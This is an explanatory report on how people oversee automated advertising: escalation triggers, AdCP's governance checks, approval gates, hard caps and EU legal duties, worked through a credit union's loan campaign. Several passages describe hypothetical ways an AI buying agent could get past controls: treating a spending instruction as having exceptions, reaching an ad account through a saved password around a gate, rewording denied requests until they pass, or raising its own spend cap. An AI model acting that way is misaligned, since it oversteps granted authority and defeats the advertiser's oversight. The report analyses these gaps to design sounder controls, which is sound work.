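# Human Oversight of Automated Advertising: Do Escalation Rules Keep Attention on High-Impact Cases?

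## What does automated advertising decide, and where do people come in?

Automated advertising is the use of software to plan campaigns, buy ad space, choose which ad each viewer sees, and check submitted ads against a platform's rules. For years, advertisers have bought much of their online advertising by setting a goal and a budget and letting software do the bidding. AI agents are newer programs, usually built on large language models, that can operate other software. They have begun to take over work that media buyers did by hand, such as setting up campaigns and moving money between them. An agent that does this for an advertiser is called a buying agent.

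Human oversight of automated advertising is how people limit, check or overrule the software. Nobody can review every decision, so companies write escalation rules that determine which decisions the software makes alone and which go to a person. These rules help only if they send people the cases where a mistake would matter.

Buying agents are in use but far from universal. IAB's *2026 Digital Video Ad Spend & Strategy Report* (2026), from the US trade body for online advertising, draws on a February and March survey of 360 digital video buyers. Of these, 21% had agents live in at least some campaigns, 20% were testing or had tested them, and 25% expected to start during the year. A smaller survey had less positive results. AdExchanger's *Publishers* (2026), a column by Jonathon Shaevitz of the vendor GrowthCode, reports that the trade magazine Digiday asked 142 brand and agency professionals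 in January, and 54% said their companies did not use such agents in their workflows at all. IAB's respondents all worked with advertising budgets of at least $1 million a year, which may explain part of the difference.

### One campaign from brief to report

Suppose a credit union has $200,000 to spend on four weeks of car loan ads across connected TV (television over the internet), social video and ordinary websites.

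A person writes the brief, which sets the goal, audience, dates and budget. An agent can turn that into a draft plan within minutes, with a proposed split between channels and a list of programmes and sites worth buying. Buyers most often use agents, or plan to, at this early stage. Among the 236 buyers in IAB's survey who had agents live, in test or on the way, about half named planning recommendations as a current or planned use, and about half named finding ad space. The share drops to 41% for allocating and pacing budgets, 28% for executing automated deals and 24% for direct orders with a media owner. Planning commits no money, so a planner has hours or days to object. But Shaevitz warns publishers in an AdExchanger column that an agent may drop them during evaluation, before any auction. This can also hurt the credit union, because its planner sees a shortlist and may never learn what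 the agent left out.

The next step is setup, in which someone enters the plan's dates, regions, audience settings and maximum bids into a demand-side platform (DSP), the software advertisers use to bid for ad space. An agent can also do this in minutes. Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, reports that the agency group Dentsu has piloted an agent for campaign setup on active campaigns, and that a configuration error can affect delivery as soon as the setup goes live. A person has ample time to intervene before then, because a campaign can stay in draft until someone activates it. A wrong region wastes no money until the campaign runs, when it could waste up to about $7,000 a day.

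The credit union also needs ads. Generative tools write headlines and edit a video into several versions, and delivery software picks a version for each viewer. A person can read twenty versions before launch, but if the software combines headlines, pictures and offers into thousands, they can realistically approve only the parts. Approved parts can still mislead in combination. For example, an interest rate that is accurate for new cars becomes misleading beside a picture of a used one.

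Before the ads run, each platform checks them and the advertiser in a process called ad review. Software compares the ad, the page it links to and often the advertiser's account with the platform's policies and the law. It then approves the ad, rejects it or holds it for a reviewer who works for the platform. The automated check can take seconds, while human review may add hours or days. The credit union can appeal a rejection, but it has no say over which ads the platform's staff examine.

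After launch, many of the ad slots are auctioned while the page or programme loads. Software estimates what this viewer is worth to the credit union and sets a bid, and an exchange picks a winner, typically in around a tenth of a second. That is too fast for a person to intervene, so people set maximum bids, daily budgets and lists of excluded sites beforehand and read the totals afterwards. On the largest platforms, even the credit union's own agent does not choose individual impressions (single showings of an ad). Ravi Patel, chief executive of the advertising technology company SWYM.ai, says in Digiday's *AI is turning ad tech into a fight for the brain* (2026) that cross-platform tools can manage what to buy and how much, while Google, Meta and Amazon still choose each impression inside their own systems.

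Budget changes are different because they rarely need to happen in seconds, even when the software can make them that fast. In TechRadar's *Where should AI agents stop and human judgement begin?*, the marketing head of the ad network PropellerAds describes how an advertiser can tell an agent to pause every push campaign with a click rate below 0.3% and raise bids by 15% on the three best performers, which the agent does without anyone opening a dashboard. If the credit union's agent proposes on Tuesday night to move $15,000 from websites to television, waiting until Wednesday morning means one night of a somewhat worse mix. The delay lets a person consider information that campaign data lack, such as the op-ed's examples of a competitor's announcement that morning, a change of priorities inside the company, and a brand problem that colleagues are handling quietly.

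AdExchanger's *How Does Agentic Buying Work In CTV?* describes such a check at InterMedia, an independent agency. For the article, InterMedia's David Nyurenberg asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how several connected TV campaigns were doing, and received a report with spending by publisher, trends and suggested improvements. The agent can also carry out changes on command, but his colleague Sydney Brower said she typically prefers to confirm in each DSP's own dashboard that every entry is correct before she gives the go-ahead. That is a better check than rereading the agent's summary, because the dashboard holds the settings that will govern the spending. InterMedia already uses this workflow for most of its campaigns that involve bidding.

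Reports let people check an agent's decisions, but they arrive late. In *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, the media executive Evgeny Popov imagines an agent with a $200,000 budget that moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of television and retail media. The first sales figures good enough to judge the change take 48 hours to arrive. By then the agent has committed $48,000, almost a quarter of the budget, and the figures are still only an estimate. A person who reads them can stop further spending but cannot recover the money already committed. Logs help staff work out afterwards what an agent did and why. According to Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*, the agency Rise, which has tested buying agents with a supermarket client, uses a log from the ad exchange PubMatic that records and time-stamps each change.

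### Two kinds of oversight

The credit union's media buyer and the platform's reviewer both count as human oversight, and their jobs have little in common.

The buyer supervises an agent that spends the advertiser's money. The buyer knows the campaign's purpose, can set the agent's limits in advance, and can compare results with the brief. The agent has no incentive to deceive anyone, but it may drift from its instructions. An anonymous attendee at an industry summit in May complained that a model "will reinterpret your intent over time", according to Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*.

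The platform's reviewer judges ads submitted by strangers, some of them fraudsters who study refusals and try again with different wording. The reviewer can rely only on the ad, the account and the rule book, and a wrong approval mostly hurts viewers who had no part in the transaction. A method that works for a buyer with a handful of approvals a day may therefore fail for a reviewer with a long queue and dishonest applicants.

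For both jobs, *human in the loop* here strictly means that a person must act before a decision takes effect. For example, the DSP does not activate a campaign until the buyer accepts it, or the platform does not run an ad until a reviewer clears it. Watching a dashboard with a stop button is a weaker arrangement. Brinsa proposes asking whether the campaign can go live before the person has approved it. The industry uses its terms more loosely, and vendors disagree on whether an "agent" by definition leaves the final decision to a person. Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, found that the marketing software company Klaviyo includes human sign-off in its definition, while Amazon's guide excludes it.

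An *escalation rule* determines which cases go to a person. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) describes an example from an industry protocol's documentation, in which an agent may spend up to $20,000 per transaction. When the agent proposes a $25,000 television buy, the purchase waits for a person to approve it. A platform's rule might instead send a reviewer every ad for loans, or every ad for which the software's confidence is low.

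A *false alarm* is an escalated case that needed no human correction. For example, the buyer opens the $25,000 request, finds that it fits the brief, and approves it unchanged. Or the platform's software holds the credit union's ad because the phrase "instant approval" is common in loan scams, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong with the ad.

A *miss* is a harmful error that the rule never escalated. Suppose the agent picks the wrong region and wastes $4,000 a day in separate small purchases. Each purchase is far below the $20,000 limit, so none is escalated, and $28,000 is wasted in a week. On the platform's side, a miss occurs when the software approves a fake loan offer or refuses a lawful ad without human review. The refusal counts because it harms the advertiser.

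Tightening a rule usually means fewer missed errors but more unnecessary reviews. With a limit of $500 per purchase, the buyer might have caught the wrong region on the first day, but would also have had to review a great many sound purchases.

### What makes a case high-impact

Companies often promise human attention for "high-impact" decisions without saying which ones they mean. WPP Media's *Establishing Trusted Standards for Agentic Video Buying*, which announces the agency group's buying agent for television and video, requires approval thresholds and accountable human oversight for "high-impact financial or activation decisions" (activation means switching a campaign on). It doesn't specify an amount. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *When the Ad Writes Itself* (2025) is slightly more concrete. It says people might step in before major purchases, when an agent's activity meets certain thresholds,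 or for sensitive content. This list mixes two ideas, the size of a payment and the nature of a message.

A workable definition of a high-impact case is a decision whose error would cause large, widespread or hard-to-reverse harm to the advertiser, the public or the person affected. The size of the loss is the easiest part to measure. Digiday reported that Henry Webster of the agency KSM Media raised a common fear at the May summit when he asked whether an agent would "blow a quarter's worth of budget in a weekend". The number of people reached matters separately, because a misleading interest rate may cost each borrower little but reach a million of them.

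Reversibility can outweigh both. A buyer can undo a bid increase in a minute, but advertisers seldom recover money spent on ads that have already run, and someone who has sent savings to a fake lender may never get them back. It also matters who bears the harm, because people who write rules notice their own losses first, so harm to outsiders needs deliberate attention.

Because these considerations can point in different directions, the same error can rank high for one party and low for another. The credit union's campaign offers some plausible cases:

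| Error | For the credit union | For the platform | For the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys $60,000 of television time at a badly wrong price | High: close to a third of the budget | Low: the sale goes through | Negligible |
| The ad promises an interest rate that few applicants can get | Moderate: complaints, perhaps legal trouble | Low to moderate: one ad among very many | High: many people apply on false terms |
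| The platform's software wrongly refuses the ads in launch week | High: the launch fails | Low: a small loss of revenue | Low |
| A fraudster spends $300 on an ad that imitates the credit union | Moderate: damage to its name | Low in revenue, higher in trust and legal risk | High: some viewers may lose their savings |

A rule based only on money would rank the $300 fraud last and miss an audience setting that keeps loan ads away from older people. The agent might choose that setting because it lowers the cost per application. The credit union's reports would then improve, and the people who never saw the offer would not know to complain. Some laws and industry protocols therefore single out fields such as lending, housing and employment, regardless of budget.

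### What agencies and brands said in 2026

Most of what is publicly known about buyers' practice comes from interviews, conference talks and company announcements. The speakers have services to sell or clients to reassure. Their statements are evidence of companies' stated policies, but they don't include how many decisions people examined or changed.

In October, David Dworin, chief product officer of the advertising technology company FreeWheel, said in Digiday's *As agencies push agentic media future* that most systems either have "a human that has to approve everything" or have very specific controls to keep the agent out of trouble.

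The drugmaker Bayer says it caps what AI tools can spend and requires people to sign off on any change an agent recommends, as Digiday (2026) reported from the May summit. Glenniss Richards, who runs digital media activation at Bayer, said the caps stop the software from favouring long-standing data partners and leaving too little money to test new ones. She gave no dollar amount for the caps. At the same summit, Emily Proctor of the agency OMD said that agents might make optimisation decisions in the second half of 2026, but that a person would still need to sign off on the work.

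WPP Media's executives have described two different rules for human oversight. Elizabeth Harden, its head of biddable strategy, said on a panel that people should be in the loop for every task and that no task should be fully autonomous, according to Brinsa. Lauren Wetzel, who oversees the group's work on agents, told Digiday that WPP requires explicit controls and approval thresholds "particularly where there's a financial or activation impact". She had already said in June that the thresholds would shift as tests showed whether people or agents decide better at each step. Digiday's *'Humans at the helm, agents in the loop'*, which carried the interview, adds that financial commitments and campaign activation require explicit human sign-off for now, and that WPP will not publish its test findings until early 2027. The two executives may agree, if Harden means only that someone is accountable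 for each task. A client would still want to know which rule applies, because under Wetzel's an agent could do a good deal of work below the threshold before anyone checked it.

Dentsu's language is similarly open to interpretation. Rebekah Shalit, its head of platforms, told Digiday that everything, including repeatable tasks such as billing and campaign reports, still requires human oversight on a sliding scale from low to high. Low oversight of a billing run might mean approving each invoice or glancing at a monthly total. In January, her colleague Ant McDonagh had predicted in Index Exchange's *How Agentic Advertising Is Moving From Theory to Action* (2026) that agency staff would move into supervisory and policymaking roles. Those roles seem to involve writing rules more than approving cases.

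Sellers of the technology tend to assume that cautious clients will automate more over time. Rajeev Goel, chief executive of PubMatic, said that some clients are "all in on AI" while others want to review each step by hand, placing them at different points on a "maturity spectrum". AdExchanger's *PubMatic Is All In On Agentic Buys* reports that buyers had run more than 120 fully agentic campaigns on PubMatic's system since January. But PubMatic gains when clients automate, and some clients may review every step because they have more to lose.

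An agency's interests can conflict with its client's. In Digiday's June article, Robert Webster, a former WPP executive who now runs an AI marketing consultancy, objected that WPP earns a margin on media it owns and asked how a client could trust an agent with that financial interest. His objection also applies to human approvers employed by the agency, who may catch a pricing error but still approve a purchase that suits the agency better than the client.

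Survey figures on actual approval policies are scarce. Shaevitz writes in her column that, according to IAB research, 40% of video buyers require human approval before an agent acts, which is far from the "every task" described on the conference stage. She does not specify which actions those buyers meant or what the other 60% do. In April, the research firm Gartner surveyed 1,300 senior marketers and found that 56% of companies were introducing AI tools without clear usage policies, according to Digiday's article on audit tools. Gartner asked about AI tools of all kinds, so the figure does not show how many buying agents run without an approval rule.

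## How do escalation rules pick the cases a person sees?

An escalation rule sorts cases before anyone has looked at them, so it has to use features that software can read, such as a price or a product category. A feature that sends a case to a person is called a trigger. Four common triggers are the amount of money, the type of action (especially whether anyone can undo it), the ad's policy category, and a low confidence score from the software.

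### The four triggers

The simplest escalation rules go by amount. AdUp's *How it works* describes a vendor's software that sits between AI assistants and ad accounts. A customer can let it automatically approve budget changes under 10% while a campaign brings in more than three times what it costs. Everything else waits for a person. In the vendor's sample case, Claude proposes raising a coffee company's daily budget from €120 to €132. The campaign brings in 3.4 times its cost, but the rise is exactly 10%, so a person has to approve the extra €12 a day. Under the same rule, a campaign with the same return and a daily budget of €100,000 could get a 9% rise, or €9,000 a day, without review. A percentage is easy to apply across many accounts, but it is a poor guide to how much an error could cost.

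IAB Tech Lab writes technical standards for online advertising, including AAMP, a set of protocols for advertising agents. In July 2026, AAMP version 2.3 also provided for approval thresholds based on value. The effect of such a threshold depends heavily on what the value covers. A limit of $20,000 per transaction would let the credit union's agent commit its whole $200,000 in ten purchases without asking anyone, while a limit of $20,000 per day would require it to ask after the first purchase.

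Some actions need a check however much money is involved. According to Walmart's *Understanding the Review*, an advertiser whose campaign is under review can change keyword bids, the budget and the end date, but not the brand's name or logo, the headline, or the page that a click leads to. A new bid changes what the advertiser pays, whereas a new headline would show shoppers something Walmart hasn't checked. A 2024 Google help page for one of its campaign types has a similar rule, under which any new or altered image, video or text goes back to policy review. Software may carry out these reviews, so neither rule guarantees that a person will see the change.

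Reversibility is hard to write into a rule because it often depends on how soon someone notices the action. A $15,000 budget increase is reversible until the agent spends the money. If the agent spends $1,000 an hour, half of it is gone after seven and a half hours. Pausing a campaign can also be irreversible if no one notices until a launch weekend has passed. A company that sorts actions into "reversible" and "irreversible" is therefore making an assumption about how quickly its staff read their reports.

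The policy category trigger depends on the subject of the ad. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard that lets AI agents find and buy ad space and manage campaigns. A programming library for the protocol (AdCP, 2026) lists four categories that require human review at any price, largely for legal reasons: fair housing, fair lending, fair employment and pharmaceutical advertising. This kind of trigger can catch a cheap ad that could do a lot of harm, if someone has labelled the campaign correctly.

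Escalation rules based on labels can be unreliable. Adobe's *Create & manage approval policies* explains how a company can require approval for marketing campaigns based on their names, among other criteria. A rule that looks for "loan" would miss a loan campaign called "Spring Drive". Adobe also lets the company stop people from approving campaigns they created, which is a useful addition to any of these triggers.

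A low-confidence rule is the only one of the four that can catch a problem nobody thought to list. The software scores its confidence in each decision, usually from 0 to 1, and a person gets the case if the score is too low. The weakness is that the software scores its own decisions and can give a wrong one a high score.

### The combined rule

A company can join several triggers into one rule. For a proposed action *a*, a compact version is:

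$$\text{escalate}(a) \iff c(a) < \tau \;\lor\; u(a) = 1 \;\lor\; m(a) > L$$

Here *c* is the confidence score, and τ (tau) is the lowest score at which the agent may act alone. *u* is 1 if nobody can undo the action and 0 otherwise. *m* is the action's cost, and *L* is the autonomous limit, the most the agent may spend without approval. The symbol ∨ means "or". The rule sends an action to a person if its confidence score is too low, if nobody can undo it, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone.

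Suppose the credit union sets τ at 0.8 and *L* at $20,000. The scores below are invented.

| Proposed action | Confidence | Can someone undo it? | Cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the bids on one website by 5% | 0.93 | Yes | None | Software |
| Buy television time | 0.97 | Yes, until it airs | $25,000 | A person, because of the cost |
| Send the membership list to a new data company | 0.95 | No | None | A person, because nobody can recall the list |
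| Move money to a site with little sales history | 0.58 | Yes, until the agent spends it | $6,000 | A person, because of the low score |

The rule joins its conditions with "or", so the television purchase goes to a person because of its cost, even though the software is 97% sure of it. Each condition that the company adds can therefore lengthen the queue but never shorten it. Suppose the company adds a fourth condition for policy categories and includes lending. Because the whole campaign advertises loans, a person would then have to approve every action in it, including the 5% bid change.

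The rule doesn't rank the cases it escalates. A purchase one dollar over the limit joins the same queue as one that would use the whole budget, so reviewers who are short on time need another way to decide what to read first.

AdUp's rule instead states when the software may act alone and leaves everything else to a person. The two approaches give the same result for the cases the rule's author anticipated, but they can differ for unexpected ones. Suppose the agent proposes showing the ads in another country at no extra cost and scores its own confidence at 0.9. The formula above would let the change through, because it is cheap and reversible and the agent is confident. AdUp's rule would hold it for review, because it isn't a budget change under 10%. Listing what the software may do takes more reviewer time than listing what it may not, but a forgotten case then causes a delay rather than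 an error.

### A budget increase under AdCP

AdCP is a project of AgenticAdvertising.Org, which, according to AdCP, is a trade association where brands, agencies, publishers and technology companies have equal votes. One part of the protocol, campaign governance, covers checks on spending. In it, a governance agent, which is separate software on the buyer's side, holds the campaign plan and checks whether a proposed action fits it. Suppose the credit union's buying agent proposes raising the television budget from $60,000 to $75,000.

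The credit union first registers a plan, before the campaign starts. Under AdCP's governance guide, the plan states the total authorised budget, how it is split between channels, which policies apply and whether a person must review the agent's actions. Every change to the plan gives it a new version number, and each check refers to one version.

The plan can also state how much money the agent may move by itself. AdCP's *Release notes* show that version 3.0 replaced three levels (full authority, limited authority and human approval) with a number, called the reallocation threshold, and a separate yes-or-no flag for human review. That was sensible, because the old scale used one setting to decide both how much money a buyer trusts an agent with and whether a person must review an ad for loans.

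The buying agent then submits its request to the governance agent twice, once before it looks for ad space and again before it buys. The second request includes the full order that it would send to the seller. The seller must also run the check itself, with its own credentials, before it commits the budget, so it doesn't have to rely on the buying agent's report of an approval. According to AdCP's *Build a Governance Agent*, the check compares the request with the plan's total budget, its human-review flag and any special policies that the buyer has added. It typically takes one to five seconds.

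The governance agent can return one of three answers. If the plan has room for $75,000 of television, the agent can return "approved", with an expiry time. AdCP's *Interface CheckGovernanceResponse* states: "A lapsed approval is no approval." The agent can also return "conditions", naming a setting to change and the reason. For example, it might accept $70,000 instead. The buying agent must then change the request and resubmit it. The third answer is "denied", which must come with at least one finding, a specific problem that the check found.

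AdCP treats a denial as an error that the buying agent can correct, and doesn't bring in a person. Under its guide, the agent should find the rule that failed, fix the request and retry. If the plan had no room for $15,000, the agent could resubmit the request at $9,000 and have it approved. That is reasonable when the amount was the only problem, but the same procedure would let an agent keep rewording a bad request until it passed, without anyone at the credit union having to be told.

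The seller can object separately. Since version 3.1, AdCP has included a reply that the seller can send when an increase exceeds its quote. The agent then needs a new quote.

For the credit union, the human-review flag overrides all of this. Its ads offer loans, and the protocol rejects any lending plan that has the flag switched off. According to the guide, the flag forces human review of every action under the plan, so the credit union's media buyer will see a $50 increase as well as the $15,000 one. Reviewing every change is manageable in a campaign with twenty changes, but hardly in one with two thousand. The safeguard also depends on honest labelling. According to the AdCP release notes, advertisers of credit, insurance, jobs and housing must declare the category themselves. Anyone who later weakens the requirement has to leave a record of a human override.

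AdCP's current response format also includes a confidence score, but the score applies to each finding, not to the decision as a whole. A score of 0.95 means that the request definitely breaks a policy, while 0.6 means that it might, depending, for example, on who is in the target audience. The governance agent can add a reason for its doubt, such as a target region that crosses a legal boundary. Whoever runs the governance agent decides what should happen at 0.6. If the check finds no problem, there is no finding and therefore no score. An uncertain approval can then look the same as a confident one, and a rule that escalates cases with low scores would miss it.

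After the purchase, the buyer reports how much money it committed, and the governance agent subtracts that amount from the plan's remaining budget. If the buyer fails to report the extra $15,000, later checks will presumably use a balance that is too high. After reporting, the buyer can read the audit log, which shows a summary by default and individual entries on request.

### What happened to the "escalated" answer

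AdCP removed a fourth answer, "escalated", which halted the action until a person had reviewed it, in the third release candidate for version 3.0. The governance guide from June 2026 correctly lists only the other three. AdCP's client documentation from May still includes "escalated", but it appears to follow an older design, since it also includes fields that the same release candidate dropped.

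A person can still review a request, but the buying agent now has to wait for the decision. The governance agent leaves the request open as an unfinished task, and the buying agent keeps checking back until the person's decision arrives as "approved", "denied" or "conditions". This is tidier for engineers because every request ends in a decision.

The old response could give the reason for an escalation, its severity, and the rank of the person who had to resolve it, such as a manager, a director, the legal department or the chief financial officer. The current response format has no field for the approver, so a company has to set up its own software to send a doubtful interest rate to a lawyer and a large television purchase to a finance director. The format also has no dedicated field to show whether a person or a program gave an approval, so anyone counting a campaign's human approvals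 would have to look elsewhere.

Campaign governance should still be treated as experimental. AdCP labels it "Experimental in 3.0" and reserves the right to change it between 3.x releases with at least six weeks' notice. The notes for version 3.1 don't announce a move to stable, but the AdCP guide for building governance agents marks "spend authority" as stable. That label may refer to the abilities an agent can claim and have tested, while the underlying messages can still change. The two guides also use different names for the total budget field. A company that builds its approval process on the protocol should expect to rebuild parts of that process.

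### How Google sorted ad images

The amount spent on an ad is a poor trigger for sending it to a platform's reviewers, because a fraudster can do serious damage with a $300 ad. Platforms have to rely more on the automated system's confidence in its decision, which they can use more than once.

Google researchers published a design of this kind for ad images in 2024. The first stage measures how closely an image matches what the policies prohibit, and decides automatically when the match is clear. Unclear cases go to a large language model, and those that are still unclear go to a human expert. The first stage is cheap enough to run on every image. The language model costs more and experts cost the most, so the design reserves them for the cases that need them.

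Experts see only the images that neither the first stage nor the language model can classify with confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million images arrive, the first stage passes on 5% as unclear, and the language model escalates 2% of those. The model then processes 50,000 images and the experts see 1,000, or one in every thousand. If engineers set the first stage to pass on 10%, the experts' queue doubles, assuming the model still escalates 2%. The settings of the two programs therefore determine both the experts' workload and which mistakes they have a chance to correct. If the first stage classifies an image wrongly but with high confidence, the image reaches neither the language model nor an expert.

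Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so a platform could now let the middle stage settle far more cases. The published design therefore explains how a tiered review works, but it is not evidence of how Google divides the work today.

### Instruction, approval gate or hard cap?

A trigger only selects a case, and the way the company has built the next step determines whether the software waits for the person. Companies use the same reassuring words for very different arrangements. Brinsa proposes checking whether the campaign can go live before the person has approved it, which separates these arrangements well.

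An instruction is a sentence in the agent's prompt or settings, such as "ask me before you spend more than $20,000". The agent will usually comply, but if it misreads the instruction, loses track of it in a long session or decides that a purchase is an exception, the purchase goes ahead. Because the campaign can go live without approval, an instruction doesn't put a human in the loop in the strict sense.

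An approval gate blocks the purchase until a person approves it. AdUp claims that its software intercepts the assistant's commands to change an ad account and turns them into proposals, which an approver can accept or refuse from a chat message or an email. The gate doesn't rely on the assistant to follow a rule about getting approval, because the commands never reach the account directly. But the assistant could bypass the gate if it had another route to the account, such as a password saved from an earlier project.

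A step called a gate may not block anything. AdCrunch's *Campaign plans* documents software in which an AI agent builds campaigns from a plan. It describes the validation of each line in the plan as the gate, and tells the agent that "walking through it is your job". This is a gate if the software blocks any line that nobody has validated, but only an instruction if the agent is merely expected to check. AdCrunch's *Campaign plan approve* suggests a real gate, since a line can't run before validation. Even so, the person approves by asking the agent to record the approval, so the agent controls the validation step. One approval also validates every draft line in the plan, including any that a colleague is still writing, and the software accepts a plan that is unfinished or allocates more money than it has. The credit union could therefore have a working gate and still approve $40,000 of television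 that nobody had finished specifying.

Whether AdCP's governance check passes the test depends on a setting. A denial blocks the action in enforce mode, but AdCP's client documentation shows that the action goes ahead in advisory mode. Version 3.0.1 added the mode to each audit log entry. Before that, a reader couldn't tell from the log whether a denial had blocked the action. Enforce mode alone doesn't guarantee a human decision, because the governance agent can approve a request in seconds with no person involved. For the $15,000 increase to depend on a person, the credit union needs both enforce mode and the human-review flag. The seller must also have a governance agent set up for the account, because other sellers don't have to run the check.

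A gate may also protect someone other than the advertiser. Prebid maintains AdCP's reference software for sellers, and a draft of its *Workflow Tools* describes such a gate. A purchase can arrive with the status "requires_approval", and it doesn't become active until someone completes the approval task, so the gate passes the test. But the approver on a seller's system would normally work for the publisher, and would check whether the publisher should accept the order, not whether the credit union should have placed it. The draft also lets agents use a command for completing tasks, so a publisher would have to make sure that the buying agent's login can't complete the agent's own approval task.

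A hard cap lets a campaign go live without anyone's approval, but the platform stops spending at the limit whatever the agent decides. If the credit union caps television at $60,000, the platform will spend no more than that, even if the agent proposes $75,000, treats that amount as approved and reports success. A cap therefore protects the advertiser from overspending at night, when no one is there to approve anything. It doesn't check whether the first $60,000 was well spent or whether an ad gives a misleading interest rate.

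Whether a limit is a hard cap depends on what happens when the money runs out and who can raise the limit. Moloco's *April 2026* (2026) release notes introduced spend caps that a platform can place on its advertisers' accounts. A cap can have the status "DEPLETED", and a campaign attached to one cap can't be switched to another. Both features suggest a firm limit, but the cap is hard only if ads stop running when the status changes to "DEPLETED". The same release also includes a command for updating a cap. An agent with access to that command could raise its own limit, and the cap would then restrain it no more than an instruction would.

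## What does the law require a person to review?

An advertiser can mostly choose its own triggers, approval gates and caps, but a few laws require human oversight of certain automated decisions. The main ones in the EU are the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK has replaced its version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions with a looser one. None of these laws requires a person to approve ad purchases in general. Suppose a credit union in Ireland runs the same car loan campaign.

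### The AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's page *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

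Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to "remain aware" that they may rely on its output too much. A provider could argue that a training slide or an on-screen warning meets this modest requirement. Whether knowing about a bias helps people resist it is an empirical question. The article sets no test of whether reviewers catch errors and no minimum number of cases for them to examine.

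Article 14 also doesn't generally require a human in the loop in the strict sense, meaning someone who must approve a high-risk system's output before anyone acts on it. Someone who watches a dashboard and can press a stop button may be enough if the risks are modest. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some policing, migration and border uses are exempt from this two-person rule.

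### Why it covers job ads but few others

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, describe this list as exhaustive. It doesn't include advertising shoes or holidays, but it does include placing targeted job advertisements, because the choice of audience determines who learns about a vacancy and can apply.

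Suppose the credit union also wants to hire a loan officer. An AI system that uses people's browsing histories to choose who sees the vacancy is high-risk under the draft guidelines, because profiling rules out any exemption. If the ad appears to every visitor to a banking news site, the system that placed it falls outside the entry. A system that places general ads about how pleasant the credit union is to work for also falls outside it, since those ads don't concern a particular vacancy. The European Commission's page *Employment* also distinguishes targeting by user characteristics on social media from only matching requirements such as a professional accreditation.

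A provider can't avoid the classification by adding a human approver. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Splitting the work between several agents doesn't avoid it either, because the draft treats agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. A buying agent sold for all kinds of campaigns is harder to classify, because classification depends on the purpose the provider defines. An agent marketed for recruitment among other things would probably count as high-risk, while one whose provider excludes recruitment probably would not.

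In the draft, the European Commission also classifies AI that optimises the targeting or delivery of political ads as high-risk, because its purpose is to influence votes. A tool that only writes slogans for a party to review and distribute does not count as high-risk.

The car loan campaign mostly falls outside the Act's high-risk rules. Annex III includes software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness, so a system that scores loan applicants is high-risk. A system that decides who sees the loan ad probably isn't, unless it also assesses their creditworthiness. AdCP is stricter here. It requires human review in four categories, and only one of them, job advertising, has its own entry in Annex III.

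Even for job ads, the oversight duty doesn't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July, and the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. Most of those standards are still unfinished, so providers have little detail on what effective oversight means in practice.

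### Rejected ads and suspended accounts

Under the DSA, a platform's software can reject an ad or suspend an advertiser by itself, but a person must be involved if the advertiser complains through the platform's internal system. Article 20(6) requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise the decision on the complaint. The platform may not make that decision "solely on the basis of automated means", as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

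The compliance guide *Content moderation* lists the decisions people can complain about, which include removing content, suspending an account and rejecting someone's report about content. The guide limits human involvement to cases where the complainant asks for it, but Article 20(6) contains no such condition.

Article 20 clearly covers a platform's suspension of an advertiser's account over its ads. It would not cover a suspension over an unpaid bill, because it concerns decisions about the content that users provide. A rejected ad is less clear-cut, because the platform stops it before it appears and so has nothing to remove. Article 20 probably still applies, since it also covers restrictions on visibility, and an ad that never runs has no visibility.

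If the platform's software wrongly rejects the credit union's ads in launch week, the credit union can complain and is entitled to a decision with human involvement. The platform must reverse the rejection if the complaint is well founded. It must act "without undue delay", but Article 20 sets no deadline in hours or days, so in a four-week campaign the ads could be restored too late for the launch. If the platform rejects the complaint, it must give reasons and tell the credit union about out-of-court dispute settlement.

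The article also doesn't specify how much a person must contribute to each decision. Qualified staff might read every complaint, or they might supervise software that drafts the answers and check a sample. The second arrangement is hard to reconcile with the ban on purely automated decisions if most answers go out unread.

The complaint system is less effective against bad ads that the platform approves. A fraudster has no reason to complain when the platform approves a fake loan offer. A viewer who reports the ad can complain if the platform leaves it up, but only after someone has recognised the fraud.

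### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or significantly affect the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). National Law Review explains that these decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies, such as when the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. Even under those two exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

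Article 22 doesn't mention advertising, so whether it applies depends on the effect of each decision. Most ad targeting, such as showing someone hiking boots instead of running shoes, has too little effect to qualify. The argument for applying Article 22 is stronger if the credit union's software offers a low interest rate only to members it selects, and nobody else can get that rate by applying. Choosing the audience then amounts to setting the price of credit. If everyone can apply for the advertised rate, not seeing the ad is a much weaker ground for a claim.

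Account suspension can have serious effects, but Article 22 protects only individuals, so the credit union couldn't rely on it. A self-employed plumber who gets most of her work through online ads would have a better case, because a suspension could cut off her income overnight. The platform might reply that automated suspension is necessary for its contract with her. If that is right, the platform may let software suspend her account, but it must offer her a human review.

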